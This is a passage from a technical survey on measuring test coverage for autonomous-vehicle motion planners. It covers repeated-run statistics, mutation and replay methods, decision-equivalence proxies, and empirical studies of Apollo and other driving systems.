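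### Comparing groups of runs

Simulations of the same scenario can vary, so parameter coverage runs each scenario several times. It then uses statistical methods to decide whether the mutant's drives differ from the original's by more than the original's drives differ from each other.

A small invented example shows how such a comparison works. A tester runs a scenario five times with each version of the planner and records the smallest distance to any other object, in metres:

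- original: 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6
- mutant: 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4

Each of the mutant's five distances is larger than all five of the original's. If the change had no effect, every way of dividing the ten numbers into two groups of five would be equally likely. There are 252 ways, and only two put the five largest numbers in one group. The probability of such a clear separation by chance is therefore 2/252, or 0.8%. This is the calculation behind the Mann-Whitney U test, which Osikowicz and colleagues suggest for comparing methods on the results of repeated simulations.

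Testers usually accept a difference as real if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With three runs of each version, the test could never kill a mutant. Even if every result from one version were higher than every result from the other, the probability of that happening by chance is 2/20, or 10%. With four runs of each, it falls to 2/70, or 2.9%. If the two sets of results overlap, the tester needs more runs.

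The Mann-Whitney test mainly detects whether one group tends to have larger values than the other. Suppose the original always passes other objects at about two metres, while a mutant passes at one metre half the time and at three metres the other half. The mutant drives quite differently, but its distances are smaller as often as they are larger, so the test may well miss the change. With very many runs, though, the test can detect a difference of a few millimetres. A tester can avoid counting such small differences by also requiring a minimum effect size. When Klikovits and Arcaini compare search methods, they report the Mann-Whitney test alongside one measure of effect size, the probability that a randomly chosen result from one group is larger than one from the other.

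### False kills in many comparisons

At the 5% level, the test can wrongly kill up to one in twenty mutants that have no effect. That risk is small for one mutant, but coverage requires many comparisons. Testing a planner with 20 parameters, at seven changed values each, in ten scenarios takes 20 × 7 × 10 = 1,400 comparisons. Even if no parameter had any effect, about 70 comparisons would count a mutant as killed.

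The effect on the coverage score is worse, because a parameter needs only one killed mutant. Each parameter has 70 comparisons. If they are independent, the chance that an irrelevant parameter looks covered is

1 − 0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 97%

The true figure would be somewhat lower, because all seven mutants in a scenario are compared with the same runs of the original. A suite could still score close to 100% from noise alone.

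One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. With 1,400 comparisons, the limit falls to 0.0036%. Nine runs of each version can't meet that limit, even if the two groups of results don't overlap at all. Ten runs of each can, but only if at most one of the 100 pairs of an original and a mutant run is in the wrong order. Such a strict test will miss many real effects, so coverage will look too low.

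Alternatively, the tester can repeat the comparison with fresh runs for every mutant that looks killed. An irrelevant change has a 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, chance of looking killed both times, so the expected number of false kills drops from 70 to 3.5. An irrelevant parameter then has about a 16% chance of looking covered.

Statistical tests have caused similar trouble in the mutation analysis of neural networks, where training the same network twice gives slightly different results. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that an existing test, given unmutated networks in place of mutants, killed them in 6% of cases. Two users could also reach opposite verdicts on the same kind of mutant because they had trained different copies. The paper therefore estimates how likely a mutant is to be killed instead. A planner's tester could similarly report,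 for example, that a parameter affects the drive in 30% of repeated experiments.

### What repetition costs

With ten runs of each version in each scenario, the example requires

(20 × 7 + 1) × 10 × 10 = 14,100 simulations

where the 1 stands for the original planner. Klikovits and Arcaini report that a simulation of Autonomoose takes one to two minutes and needs a graphics processor. At that rate, measuring the coverage of a single test suite would take 10 to 20 days on one machine, compared with one to two days without repetition. Running several simulations at once on the same machine could disturb their timing, so Klikovits and Arcaini gave each simulation in their own experiments a separate machine. They used nearly 180 machine-days.

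Laurent and his co-authors tested parameter coverage on Autonomoose. They found that the criterion distinguishes between scenarios, and that suitable heuristics can keep the computation manageable. A criterion must distinguish between scenarios to help in choosing tests, but this result doesn't show whether the scenarios that cover more parameters also find more faults.

The definition allows the tester to skip a parameter's remaining mutants and scenarios as soon as one of its mutants is killed. In the example, a parameter covered at the first attempt needs ten runs beyond those of the original, whereas one that is never covered needs 700. Most of the computing time therefore goes into parameters that the suite doesn't cover.

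A tester can also try each mutant with only a few runs and repeat the runs only for the promising ones. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) uses this approach for a related task, cutting a long failing test down to the part that causes the failure. The program accepts a shorter version provisionally, postpones the repeated runs, and goes back if they don't confirm the result. This saved time in experiments with lifts, a mobile robot and a robotic arm. The shortened tests also often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left out stretches that added random variation. Shorter scenarios might also reduce the number of runs needed to test a planner.

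Repeated runs also use up simulations when searching for new scenarios, and noise misleads the search, because an algorithm that keeps the best-scoring scenarios will keep some that scored well by chance. Klikovits and Arcaini reduce this effect by averaging each result with those of similar scenarios that the search has already run. With a budget of 500 simulations, averaging over 50 scenarios gave better results than running each scenario five times, although the advantage disappeared when they changed a setting of the search algorithm. When the goal is coverage, the planner can make different decisions in two similar scenarios, and averaging their results would blur the change the tester is looking for.

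### Replaying what the planner received

DeFT, the method of Huai and colleagues, avoids repeated simulation by recording the planner's input messages from the bus during one drive and feeding them to the planner again. For each planned path, DeFT reconstructs the frame, which is the set of messages the planner used in that cycle.

The recording doesn't show directly which messages these were, so DeFT estimates them. The arrival of a certain message, such as a new prediction, starts the planning cycle, so the planner must have assembled the frame after that message arrived and before it published the path. DeFT picks a moment in this interval and favours the newest messages available then. It never uses a message older than the one of the same kind in the previous frame. It then runs the planner on all the frames in their original order, because the planner carries some information from one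 cycle to the next.

Saving the inputs inside the planner would avoid the guesswork but disturb the timing. When the researchers tried it, each cycle took about 50 milliseconds longer than the usual 220.

The evaluation of DeFT used 6,158 scenarios generated for Apollo by eight published test generators. The ego vehicle collided in 658 of them. When these scenarios were run nine more times, each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, and only 471 (72%) recurred in every round. A tester who reran each scenario once and kept only the collisions that recurred would lose 60 to 94 collisions.

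DeFT reproduced the faulty planned path every time in all 658 cases. It also came much closer to the original drive in ordinary cycles. The next table shows how many of the 231,463 planned paths each method reproduced. A path counts as reproduced if its distance from the original path is within the tolerance. This distance combines the gaps between the two paths at all of their points.

| Tolerance | Ordinary rerun (average) | DeFT |
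|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1,116 (0.5%) | 224,888 (97.2%) |
| 0.1 m | 52,586 (22.7%) | 228,956 (98.9%) |
| 6.99 m | 166,729 (72.0%) | 229,915 (99.3%) |

Where DeFT failed to reproduce a path exactly, it had probably guessed the wrong messages. Results were similar on Autoware, where at least three quarters of the replayed paths matched the originals almost perfectly, although many of those scenarios involved little more than driving straight ahead.

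Replay also saves time when a developer wants to see a collision again. Rerunning the scenario until the collision recurred took 57 to 334 seconds on average, depending on the test generator, while replay took 15 to 79 seconds.

The result for the 658 collisions is limited because a replayed test fails only if the planner produces a path close to the known faulty one. If a developer changes the planner and it now hits the same vehicle on a different path, the test passes. The test can confirm that an old mistake is gone, but a tester needs another oracle to judge the new path.

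### What replay would do for weight and parameter coverage

Huai and colleagues point out that replay gives mutation analysis a stable setting, though they don't try the combination. A tester would record one drive per scenario with the original planner, then run the original and every mutant on the recorded frames. If the planner is deterministic, any difference between a mutant's path and the original's must come from the changed parameter. Errors in reconstructing the frames would do little harm, because both versions receive the same frames. In the example with 20 parameters, ten recorded drives and 1,410 replays would replace 14,100 simulations, with no statistical test and no false kills from noise.

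Replay would be identical to a simulation with the same message timing up to the first cycle in which the original and the mutant choose different paths. If a mutant chooses the same path as the original in every frame, it would have driven the whole scenario in the same way, so the tester can rule it out, at least for that timing.

After the first different decision, however, the recording no longer matches the drive the mutant would have produced. Suppose the original pulls out to pass the parked car, but the mutant would wait. In the next frame, the ego vehicle is already moving into the opposite lane because the original drove it there, so the mutant has to plan from a position it would never have reached. Replay can't show whether the mutant would have waited safely, blocked the street or pulled out two seconds later into the path of the oncoming car.

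Replay therefore cannot use the safety and comfort oracles of weight coverage, which need the smallest distance and the largest acceleration over a complete drive. Replay can also make a parameter look more important than it is. Apollo plans at least eight seconds ahead but replaces the plan within a fraction of a second. If a mutant changes only the last second of each plan, the ego vehicle may never drive the part that differs.

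A tester could combine the two methods by first using replay to find which mutants change a decision, and in which cycle they first do so. The tester would then run repeated simulations only for those mutants, to see what the changed decision leads to. If replay showed that 100 of the 140 mutants changed no decision in any scenario, the remaining 40 and the original would need 4,100 simulations instead of 14,100.

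## When do two paths count as the same decision?

Replay can show that a mutant planned a different path from the original, but the tester must still judge whether the two paths are different decisions. Two paths a centimetre apart are obviously the same decision, and overtaking the parked car is obviously different from stopping behind it. For cases in between, the tester needs a decision-equivalence proxy, a computable rule that sorts decisions or paths into classes and treats all members of a class as the same. The tester could then count how many kinds of decision a suite has exercised.

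The same question arises when testers count failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes 330 scenarios generated by DoppelTest, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only 4 of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 repeated them, differing only in objects that should not have affected the ego vehicle's driving.

### Four tests of a proxy

One test can stand for a whole class of decisions only if the proxy meets four requirements.

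1. It must be a true equivalence relation. Each path must be equivalent to itself, and equivalence must work in both directions. If path 1 is equivalent to path 2, and path 2 to path 3, then path 1 must also be equivalent to path 3. This last property, transitivity, keeps the classes from overlapping, so that a tester can count them.
2. There must be few enough classes for a test suite to cover.
3. A program must be able to compute which class a path belongs to.
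4. The members of a class must pass or fail together.

A rule can easily meet three of the four requirements. One that puts all paths in a single class meets the first three, and one that puts each path in its own class meets all but the second.

### Distance thresholds

The simplest proxy is to count two paths as the same if they are never more than a certain distance apart, say one metre. The position oracle of weight coverage compares paths this way.

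Suppose three paths with the same timing run side by side past a parked car, each 0.6 metres to the left of the one before. The first and second count as the same, and so do the second and third. But the first and third are 1.2 metres apart, which is over the one-metre limit, so they count as different. The rule is therefore not transitive, so it doesn't sort paths into separate classes.

A program can force the paths into classes, but the number of classes depends on the order in which it processes them. If it starts with the path at 0 metres and adds every path within a metre of it, the path at 1.2 metres forms a second class. If it starts with the path at 0.6 metres, all three end up in one class. Alternatively, it could join any paths connected by a chain of small steps, but a row of paths 0.6 metres apart, running from one kerb to the other, would then form a single class.

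Weight coverage avoids this problem because it only compares each mutant with the original and never counts classes. A tester who wants to count classes can round positions, for example by dividing the street into strips one metre wide. This gives a true equivalence relation, though it puts paths at 0.95 and 1.05 metres in different classes. It also creates many classes. If the tester records the car's strip once a second for eight seconds on a street seven metres wide, there are 7⁸ possible sequences, or about 5.8 million, including sequences no car could drive.

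A threshold of one metre would probably put all three paths in the running example into different classes. Path B (the gentle curve) keeps the ego vehicle in the opposite lane for longer than path A (the sharp swerve), so the two are likely to be more than a metre apart at some point. On path C, the ego vehicle stays behind the parked car. But the same threshold can also put a safe path and a crash in the same class. If one path clears the parked car by half a metre, a path 0.6 metres closer hits it.

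### Classes from topology

Topology, the branch of mathematics that studies which shapes can deform into each other, provides a way to classify paths without using a distance. *Interactive Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Joint Optimization* (Chen, Veer and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition, in which two paths with the same start and end belong to the same homotopy class if and only if one can deform continuously into the other without crossing an obstacle. Lercher and Althoff note that all paths in a class must therefore go round each obstacle on the same side.

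When obstacles move, a flat map is not enough to tell two decisions apart. The ego vehicle can drive straight on before or after a pedestrian crosses the street, and both paths are the same line on the map. In *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2024) add time as a third axis. A standing obstacle becomes an upright column, and a moving one becomes a slanted column. The two paths run on opposite sides of the pedestrian's column, and neither can deform into the other without a collision.

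In the street with the parked car, path A turns into path B if the ego vehicle swings out less sharply and stays out a little longer, so A and B share a class. Suppose that on path C the ego vehicle waits for the oncoming car to pass and then also overtakes. Turning A into C means gradually delaying the overtaking manoeuvre. At some point, the delay puts the ego vehicle beside the parked car at the same time as the oncoming car. Three cars don't fit side by side on a two-lane street, so C belongs to a different class.

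This comparison assumes that the paths end in the same place at the same time, but a planner's candidate paths usually don't. After eight seconds, the ego vehicle is far down the road on path A, perhaps a few metres further back on path B, and still behind the parked car on path C. Strictly, the definition doesn't apply to any pair of these paths. For this reason, Söntges and Althoff (2017), in *Computing Possible Driving Corridors for Automated Vehicles*, argue that homotopy does not apply directly to automated driving.

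According to de Groot and colleagues, checking whether two paths share a class can also be slow, so their planner uses approximations that run in real time. One of these, the winding number, tracks the angle between the robot and each obstacle.

### Paths with different ends

Chen and colleagues also use angles, and they extend homotopy to paths that start together but end in different places. They call the result free-end homotopy. For each nearby road user, a program computes Δθ, the total angle through which the line from that road user to the ego vehicle turns during the path. It then compares Δθ with a threshold θ̂ to assign one of three modes:

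- clockwise, if Δθ is below −θ̂
- stationary, if Δθ is between −θ̂ and θ̂
- counter-clockwise, if Δθ is above θ̂

The full definition has further modes for vehicles that circle each other, but Chen and colleagues found these three sufficient for typical driving. The path's mode vector is the list of modes for all nearby road users.

The next table applies this to the street with the parked car. Traffic drives on the right, the threshold is 60 degrees, and the paths are long enough for the oncoming car to pass. The last row follows path C further, until the ego vehicle has also passed the parked car.

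| Path | Angle around the parked car | Angle around the oncoming car | Mode vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharp swerve | −180° | about +175° | clockwise, counter-clockwise |
| B: gentle curve | −180° | about +175° | clockwise, counter-clockwise |
| C: wait | 0° | about +165° | stationary, counter-clockwise |
| C, then overtake | −180° | about +175° | clockwise, counter-clockwise |

As intended, A and B share a class and C has its own. Chen and colleagues prove that free-end homotopy is an equivalence relation and that each mode vector corresponds to exactly one class. Their proof uses the fact that each mode confines the end of the path to a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The overlap of the regions for all the road users is also convex, so the end of one path can slide in a straight line to the end of the other without changing any mode.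 This reduces the problem to paths with the same ends.

The last row shows a weakness of the mode vector as a testing proxy. Overtaking at once and overtaking after a wait have the same mode vector, although only one of them requires a gap in the traffic. The angles record which side the vehicles pass each other on, but not the order in which they pass. They are also measured from the centre of each car and ignore its width, which distinguished path A from path C in the argument about three cars side by side. Whether path C counts as a different decision from path A therefore depends on how far ahead the planner looks.

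*Spatiotemporal Motion Planning with Combinatorial Reasoning for Autonomous Driving* (Esterle, Hart and colleagues, 2022) attributes a broader objection to Söntges and Althoff, that following the mathematical definition of homotopy does not group paths in a way that suits driving. In response, its planner also records the order in which the car passes objects. It describes each path in a small formal language, with statements such as "object 1 is passed left, then object 2 is passed right". In this language, overtaking before the oncoming car goes by is a different manoeuvre from overtaking afterwards.

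The number of classes is a problem in busy traffic, because three modes for each of n road users give up to 3ⁿ mode vectors. Chen and colleagues' planner considers up to 16 other road users, which allows about 43 million vectors. Most are unrealistic, since distant vehicles almost always count as stationary and many gaps are too narrow to drive through. The planner samples some paths, keeps the best one for each mode vector that occurs, and works with six classes at a time. A tester could also count only the vectors that occur, but would then have no fixed total for computing a percentage.

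Esterle and colleagues get shorter lists by considering where each road user is relative to the ego vehicle's route. If a pedestrian crosses the route, the ego vehicle has four options: go before, go after, or steer round to the left or right. For a vehicle ahead in the same lane it has three, because it can't go before that vehicle. For an oncoming car that stays in its own lane it has only one. A street with one of each has 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 combinations, and the planner discards those that are geometrically impossible. The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of road users.

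Both groups designed their classes for planning, and for that purpose the classes correspond to what a person would call a decision. In one scene from Chen and colleagues, changing one vehicle's mode from stationary to clockwise changes the plan from staying in lane to changing lanes.

But one path in a class can pass while another fails. The planner without a safety margin overtakes the parked car whether the gap is 45 metres or 55 metres. Both paths have the same mode vector and the same order of events, but only the one with the 55-metre gap is safe.

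### Grouping decisions by their reasons

Topology describes what the ego vehicle does, and the weights of the cost function can help explain why. Weight coverage records which weights affect a drive. A tester can also use this information to group decisions, treating two as the same if the same weights affect both.

This proxy separates decisions that look identical on the road. In an earlier example, the ego vehicle waited behind the parked car in two scenes, once because an oncoming car added 10 to the cost of overtaking and once because a solid line did. The two decisions fall into different classes because the first changes only if the tester sets the weight for oncoming cars to zero, and the second only if the tester does the same for solid lines.

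Grouping by reasons can also put opposite decisions into the same class. The table shows three versions of the street, with invented costs. Paths A, B and C have lateral accelerations of 3, 1 and 0, as before, and the weight on lateral acceleration is 0.4.

| Other costs of A, B and C | Total costs | Choice | Choice with weight × 0 | Choice with weight × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 7 | 3.2, 4.4, 7 | A | A | C |
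| 3.5, 4, 7 | 4.7, 4.4, 7 | B | A | C |
| 6.5, 6.8, 7 | 7.7, 7.2, 7 | C | A | C |

The weight on lateral acceleration matters in all three versions, so if no other weight matters, all three decisions belong to one class. The tester can tell them apart by also recording whether raising or lowering the weight changes the chosen path. Path A has the most lateral acceleration of the candidates, so only a higher weight displaces it. Path C has the least, so only a lower weight displaces it. Path B lies between them, and a change in either direction displaces it.

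For a planner with six weights, recording only which ones matter gives 2⁶ = 64 classes. Recording the direction as well gives each weight four possible states (neither, higher, lower or both), for 4⁶ = 4,096 classes. Both versions are equivalence relations, because each decision gets exactly one label.

The labels also take little computation. The tester rescores the same candidates with two changed values for each weight, which makes 12 scorings per decision and requires no new simulation. A twenty-second drive with 200 decisions needs 2,400 scorings, which would take about 19 seconds at the 8 milliseconds that FRENETIX takes to process 800 candidates.

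The fourth requirement is again the difficult one. The safety margin in the running example is not a weight, so the decisions at 45 and 55 metres can have the same reasons even though only one is safe. Like weight coverage, the proxy can't reveal a forgotten term and works only if the tester can read the weights.

### Clusters of recorded driving

A tester can also have a program find the classes in recordings. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) does this in a fuzzer for Apollo. This is meant to avoid finding the same crash repeatedly, since a single scenario can take tens of seconds to run and engineers have to analyse every failure.

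The program first runs a set of initial scenarios and records the ego vehicle's motion, filling in the states between recorded moments that are far apart. It then slides a short window along each recording and computes features that describe how the motion changes within the window. A clustering algorithm sorts windows with similar features into a fixed number of groups, called abstract states. Each drive is then represented as a sequence of these states.

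When the fuzzer generates a new scenario, it compares the scenario's sequence with those of the scenarios it has kept. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the fuzzer counts the scenario as new behaviour, keeps it for further mutation and updates the clusters. It also keeps a scenario that brings the ego vehicle closer to a violation than the scenario it was mutated from did. The violations are hitting another vehicle, touching a line that the vehicle must not cross, and ending more than a metre from the destination.

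BehAVExplor found 16 unique violations in Apollo. On average, it detected 61.8% more violations than the methods it was compared with, and 7.2 more unique violations than the best of them.

As a proxy, the method only partly meets the first requirement. At any moment, each window belongs to exactly one cluster, so the clusters are equivalence classes. But the method compares whole drives using a distance threshold, which has the same transitivity problem as the one-metre rule. The clusters also change whenever the program updates them, so two windows that counted as the same before an update may count as different afterwards. Coverage percentages from before and after an update would therefore not be comparable.

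The tester chooses the number of clusters. The program needs only recordings, not access to the planner. With enough clusters, paths A and B could fall into different classes, because a sharp swerve and a gentle curve have different accelerations. But the clusters group similar motions even when their causes differ. For example, stopping behind a parked car looks much like stopping at a red light, but a planner may handle one correctly and the other badly.

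### Scenes that should not change the decision

Equivalence between scenes can be easier to establish than equivalence between paths. If a tester places a traffic cone well away from the ego vehicle's best path, that path should remain the best. A planner that now takes a different one has made a poor decision in at least one of the two scenes, even if it hits nothing. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Decictor*, search for such cases. (All three makers of BehAVExplor belong to this team.)

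The method starts with a scene in which people have confirmed that the planner takes the best path. It then adds traffic cones or vehicles, or removes or replaces ones it added earlier. To place a new vehicle, it computes the area the vehicle could reach in the next two seconds. It then subtracts the areas the ego vehicle and the other road users will sweep through in that time. The new vehicle may move only in the remaining area.

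After each simulation, the program checks whether the ego vehicle still took the same path. It divides the map into squares of two metres and lists the squares that each path crosses. The paths count as the same if

squares crossed by both paths / squares crossed by at least one path > 0.6

For example, suppose each path crosses 50 squares. If they share 40, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, and the paths count as the same decision. If they share 36, the ratio is 36/64, or 0.56, and they count as different decisions.

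This similarity threshold isn't transitive either, but that causes no trouble here because the program compares every new path with the same original. However, the list of squares contains no times, so the check can't distinguish an ego vehicle that overtakes the parked car at once from one that waits behind it and later overtakes along the same line.

The researchers tested Apollo 7.0 in six initial scenes, including turns, a U-turn and an intersection. They gave each run four hours and repeated each experiment ten times. In the table, the first column of numbers shows the average number of poor decisions each method found across the six scenes. The second includes only those that all the researchers agreed were worse than the original path.

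| Method | Poor decisions found | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Decictor | 63.9 | 38.7 |
| Random changes that leave the best path free | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| BehAVExplor | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| Unrestricted random changes | 16.7 | 9.5 |

Of seven existing tools that search for safety violations, BehAVExplor found the most cases, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its search for diverse behaviour. But it did hardly better than unrestricted random changes, and slightly worse than them after the human check. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the existing tools were built to find crashes.

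In one case, Decictor placed two obstacles near the exit of a junction. The ego vehicle was 2.1 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, and the original path was still free, but Apollo treated the lane as impassable and took a worse path from the next lane. In another case, a slow vehicle in the distance would have moved on by the time the ego vehicle arrived, but Apollo treated it as stationary and abandoned a lane change.

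People rejected about 39% of Decictor's findings. Part of the reason may be that a path can remain free without remaining the best. When the researchers drove the ego vehicle along its original path in the changed scenes, it could complete the task in 97.9% of them, but a driver might sensibly give a row of cones more room than necessary. Agreement also varied by type of scene. People confirmed all 9.0 findings for following a lane, but only 1.1 of 5.8 for the scene with the lowest agreement.

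These results matter for coverage as well as for fault-finding. A scenario-coverage tool would probably put a junction and the same junction with two harmless cones in one class, and mark both as covered after testing either. But testing Apollo's planner in one scene would not show how it behaves in the other.

### When one test can speak for a range

Li and colleagues address the fourth requirement directly by asking what must be true of a driving system for the result of one test to carry over to others. They consider only situations with a single conflict, in which the ego vehicle must cross or join the route of an arriving vehicle that has priority, and another vehicle is standing some distance beyond the point where the routes meet. Changing lanes to overtake is one such situation.

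The ego vehicle can decide to wait, as on path C, or to go first, as on paths A and B. If it goes first, it must reach the meeting point before the arriving vehicle and then still be able to stop behind the standing one. The arriving vehicle drives at the speed limit, which is the hardest case.

Suppose the meeting point is 32 metres away. The ego vehicle accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 6, and the arriving vehicle drives at 15 metres per second. The smallest distances at which going first is safe are as follows.

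| Ego vehicle's initial speed | Time to the meeting point | Arriving vehicle at least | Speed at the meeting point | Standing vehicle at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 4.0 s | 60 m away | 12.0 m/s | 12.0 m beyond |
| 6 m/s | 3.4 s | 51 m away | 12.8 m/s | 13.7 m beyond |

To let one test speak for many, Li and colleagues need three assumptions.

The first is rationality. A driving system is rational if it passes every test that is easier than one it has already passed. A test is easier than another if every safe way of driving in the harder test is also safe in the easier one. At an initial speed of 4 metres per second, the hardest test for going first has the arriving vehicle 60 metres away and the standing vehicle 12 metres beyond the meeting point. If a rational system passes it, the tester can skip all tests with larger distances. In the street with the parked car, this assumption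 would make a test with a 90-metre gap redundant once the system had passed one with a 70-metre gap.

If the planner is rational, its tests form an order rather than separate classes, because passing at 60 metres implies passing at 90 but not the reverse.

The second assumption is determinacy, which is not the same as determinism. A system is determinate if a test started from any state it passed through in an earlier drive continues exactly as that drive did. For example, a car braking at a constant 5 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second stops in 40 metres. After 17.5 metres it has slowed to 15 metres per second, and a new test started at that speed would stop in 22.5 metres, the same distance that remained in the first test. One test would therefore cover all the states along the way.

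The third assumption is monotonicity, which lets a tester divide speeds into intervals. If a higher speed never shortens the braking distance, a car that can stop in time from 20 metres per second can also do so from any lower speed. For going first, the tester must consider both ends of the interval. The car takes longest to reach the meeting point when it starts at the lowest speed, so that speed determines how far away the arriving vehicle must be. Starting at the highest speed makes the car reach the meeting point faster and so determines the room needed for braking. In the example, going first is safe from any speed between 4 and 6 metres per second if the arriving vehicle is at least 60 metres away and the standing vehicle is at least 13.7 metres beyond the meeting point.

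This rule leaves out some safe cases. From 6 metres per second, for instance, going first is already safe when the arriving vehicle is 55 metres away, but the rule for the interval excludes that case. Li and colleagues define coverage as the share of all safe cases that the intervals include. Narrower intervals raise coverage but require more tests.

### Eight driving systems that break the assumptions

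Li and colleagues then checked whether real systems are rational and determinate. They tested four modular systems (Apollo, Autoware and the built-in drivers of the simulators CARLA and LGSVL) and four based on neural networks (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive).

| Assumption | Systems that violated it |
|---|---|
| Rationality | 5 of 8 |
| Determinacy when accelerating | 8 of 8 |
| Determinacy when braking | 7 of 8 |

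Apollo and all four neural systems behaved irrationally. When changing lanes, Apollo failed unsafely in 3.9% of tests even though it had passed harder ones. The neural systems did so in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests, counting only the situations where such failures occurred. Apollo also waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of the tests that required it to merge at a yield sign.

The other three systems may look better than they are, because a system that fails every test can't pass a hard one and then fail an easier one. Autoware, for example, didn't move into the other lane in any of the lane-change tests.

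Irrelevant objects also changed decisions, as they did in Decictor's scenes. LMDrive merged in front of an approaching vehicle 35 metres away. With a second vehicle added behind the first, 45 metres away, LMDrive waited for both, although the second didn't make merging in front of the first any more dangerous.

The failures of determinacy are more surprising because they concern elementary manoeuvres. In one test, CARLA's driver started 11.05 metres from a meeting point, travelling at 5 metres per second. It accelerated, reaching 6.3 metres per second after 2.7 metres, and got through safely. When a new test started from that second position and speed, with the arriving vehicle where it had been at that moment, the driver accelerated less and collided.

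Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it started braking at that speed than when it had slowed to it from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres. These systems evidently respond to more than current positions and speeds, such as information left over from earlier cycles. A proxy based only on the present scene will therefore group decisions that can turn out differently.

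Apollo's braking may also violate monotonicity, which Li and colleagues did not test separately. If Apollo brakes at more than about 2.8 metres per second squared, it covers less than 26 metres while slowing from 30 to 27.5 metres per second. In that case, it needs more distance to stop from 27.5 metres per second than from 30.

The most common failures were unrelated to these assumptions. All eight systems misjudged cases close to the point where waiting becomes the only safe choice, and went first when they should have waited. Transfuser made this mistake in 71.5% of the tests at intersections with yield signs. Tests near this point are therefore worth running even if their results do not carry over to easier cases.

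Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design driving systems to be rational and determinate, so that testers can rely on both properties. They show that a system is determinate if it computes each step only from the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings. They find it hard to imagine how developers could design a neural network to guarantee rationality.

Until then, a tester can check for rationality by running randomly chosen easier tests after the hard ones have passed. This takes many runs because the failures are rare. If 3.9% of the tests fail, as in Apollo's lane changes, the tester needs 76 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 1.7%, the lowest rate among the neural systems, the tester needs 175.

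## What can be covered without looking inside the planner?

A tester who can't read or change a planner's weights can still record what surrounds the ego vehicle, where it drives and how each test ends. Black-box criteria use only this kind of information. One of them, scenario coverage, requires someone to choose its classes in advance. Others derive their classes from a map, sensor readings, traffic law or earlier failures. With any of them, the tester has to judge, without looking inside the planner, whether two tests exercised the same decision.

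### Roads, trajectories and other road users

The map is the easiest thing to cover. Route coverage, a criterion from 2021, counts types of route, so a second left turn at a similar junction adds nothing to the score. Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, mention work by Tang and colleagues that similarly classifies scenarios by map topology. Such a criterion reveals when a test suite contains no left turn. But the street with the parked car is the same road whether or not another car is approaching, so one drive covers it, whichever decision the planner makes.

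Roads matter more when a system only has to stay on them. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses coverage to decide which roads to test first. The systems under test had learned to drive by imitation. A test failed if the car left the road, and the car never had to decide whether to pass or wait. Over 36 test campaigns, the first failure came a median of 78 times sooner than in random order, and 95 times sooner in the best case. On a scale from 0 to 1 measuring how early failures were found, the coverage-based order scored 0.9 and random order scored 0.2.

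Trajectory coverage, introduced in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing* (Hu et al., 2021), measures which regions of the road a scenario uses. If the tester divides the street into small cells, for example, the sharp swerve and the gentle curve around the parked car may cross different cells. However, a vehicle that passes the parked car at once can cross the same cells as one that first waits for the oncoming car. Toledo (2025) objects in *SD4AS*, a dissertation on safe driving, that the measure oversimplifies the structure of the road and ignores everything else on it.

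*Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) measures how much of the relevant range of other road users' behaviour appears in a simulation. This can expose gaps in a test suite. In Laurent and colleagues' simulator, for example, oncoming drivers never brake to let the ego vehicle through, and a behaviour count would reveal that omission. It still wouldn't show how the planner responded, because an oncoming driver's braking is counted as covered whether the ego vehicle pulls out or stays put.

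### The space within reach

PhysCov, short for physical coverage, combines the vehicle's surroundings with its own motion (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023). It assumes that sensor readings give each environment a spatial signature, and that objects the vehicle can't physically reach have less influence on its behaviour. Without the second assumption, a tree 150 metres away would make two otherwise identical scenes count as different, and coverage would rise with almost every metre driven.

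An invented example shows how the calculation can work. The ego vehicle is driving at 10 metres per second behind the parked car, and the tester considers what it could reach in the next two seconds. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it gets at most

10 × 2 + ½ × 2 × 2² = 24 metres

straight ahead. Suppose that it can get 16 metres diagonally and 8 metres further to the side. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest object in five directions. The tester replaces any reading beyond the vehicle's reach with the reach itself, then rounds down to a multiple of five.

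| Direction | Sensor reading | Reach | Shorter of the two | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 6 m | 8 m | 6 m | 5 |
| Left | 40 m (oncoming car) | 16 m | 16 m | 15 |
| Ahead | 15 m (parked car) | 24 m | 15 m | 15 |
| Right | 9 m | 16 m | 9 m | 5 |
| Far right | 4 m | 8 m | 4 m | 0 |

The signature of this moment is (5, 15, 15, 5, 0). It would be the same if the oncoming car were 70 metres away. If the ego vehicle drove at 15 metres per second instead, its reach to the left might grow to 26 metres, and the signature would become (5, 25, 15, 5, 0) even if the street were otherwise the same. This is intended, because the same street requires different driving at a higher speed.

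*PhysCov* argues that tests with the same signatures probably exercise the same behaviour, so a test with a new signature raises the coverage. The tester can describe the reachable region more finely, but this takes more effort. At the lower speed in the example, rounding to five metres allows 2 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 320 signatures, and rounding to one metre allows 9 × 17 × 25 × 17 × 9 = 585,225.

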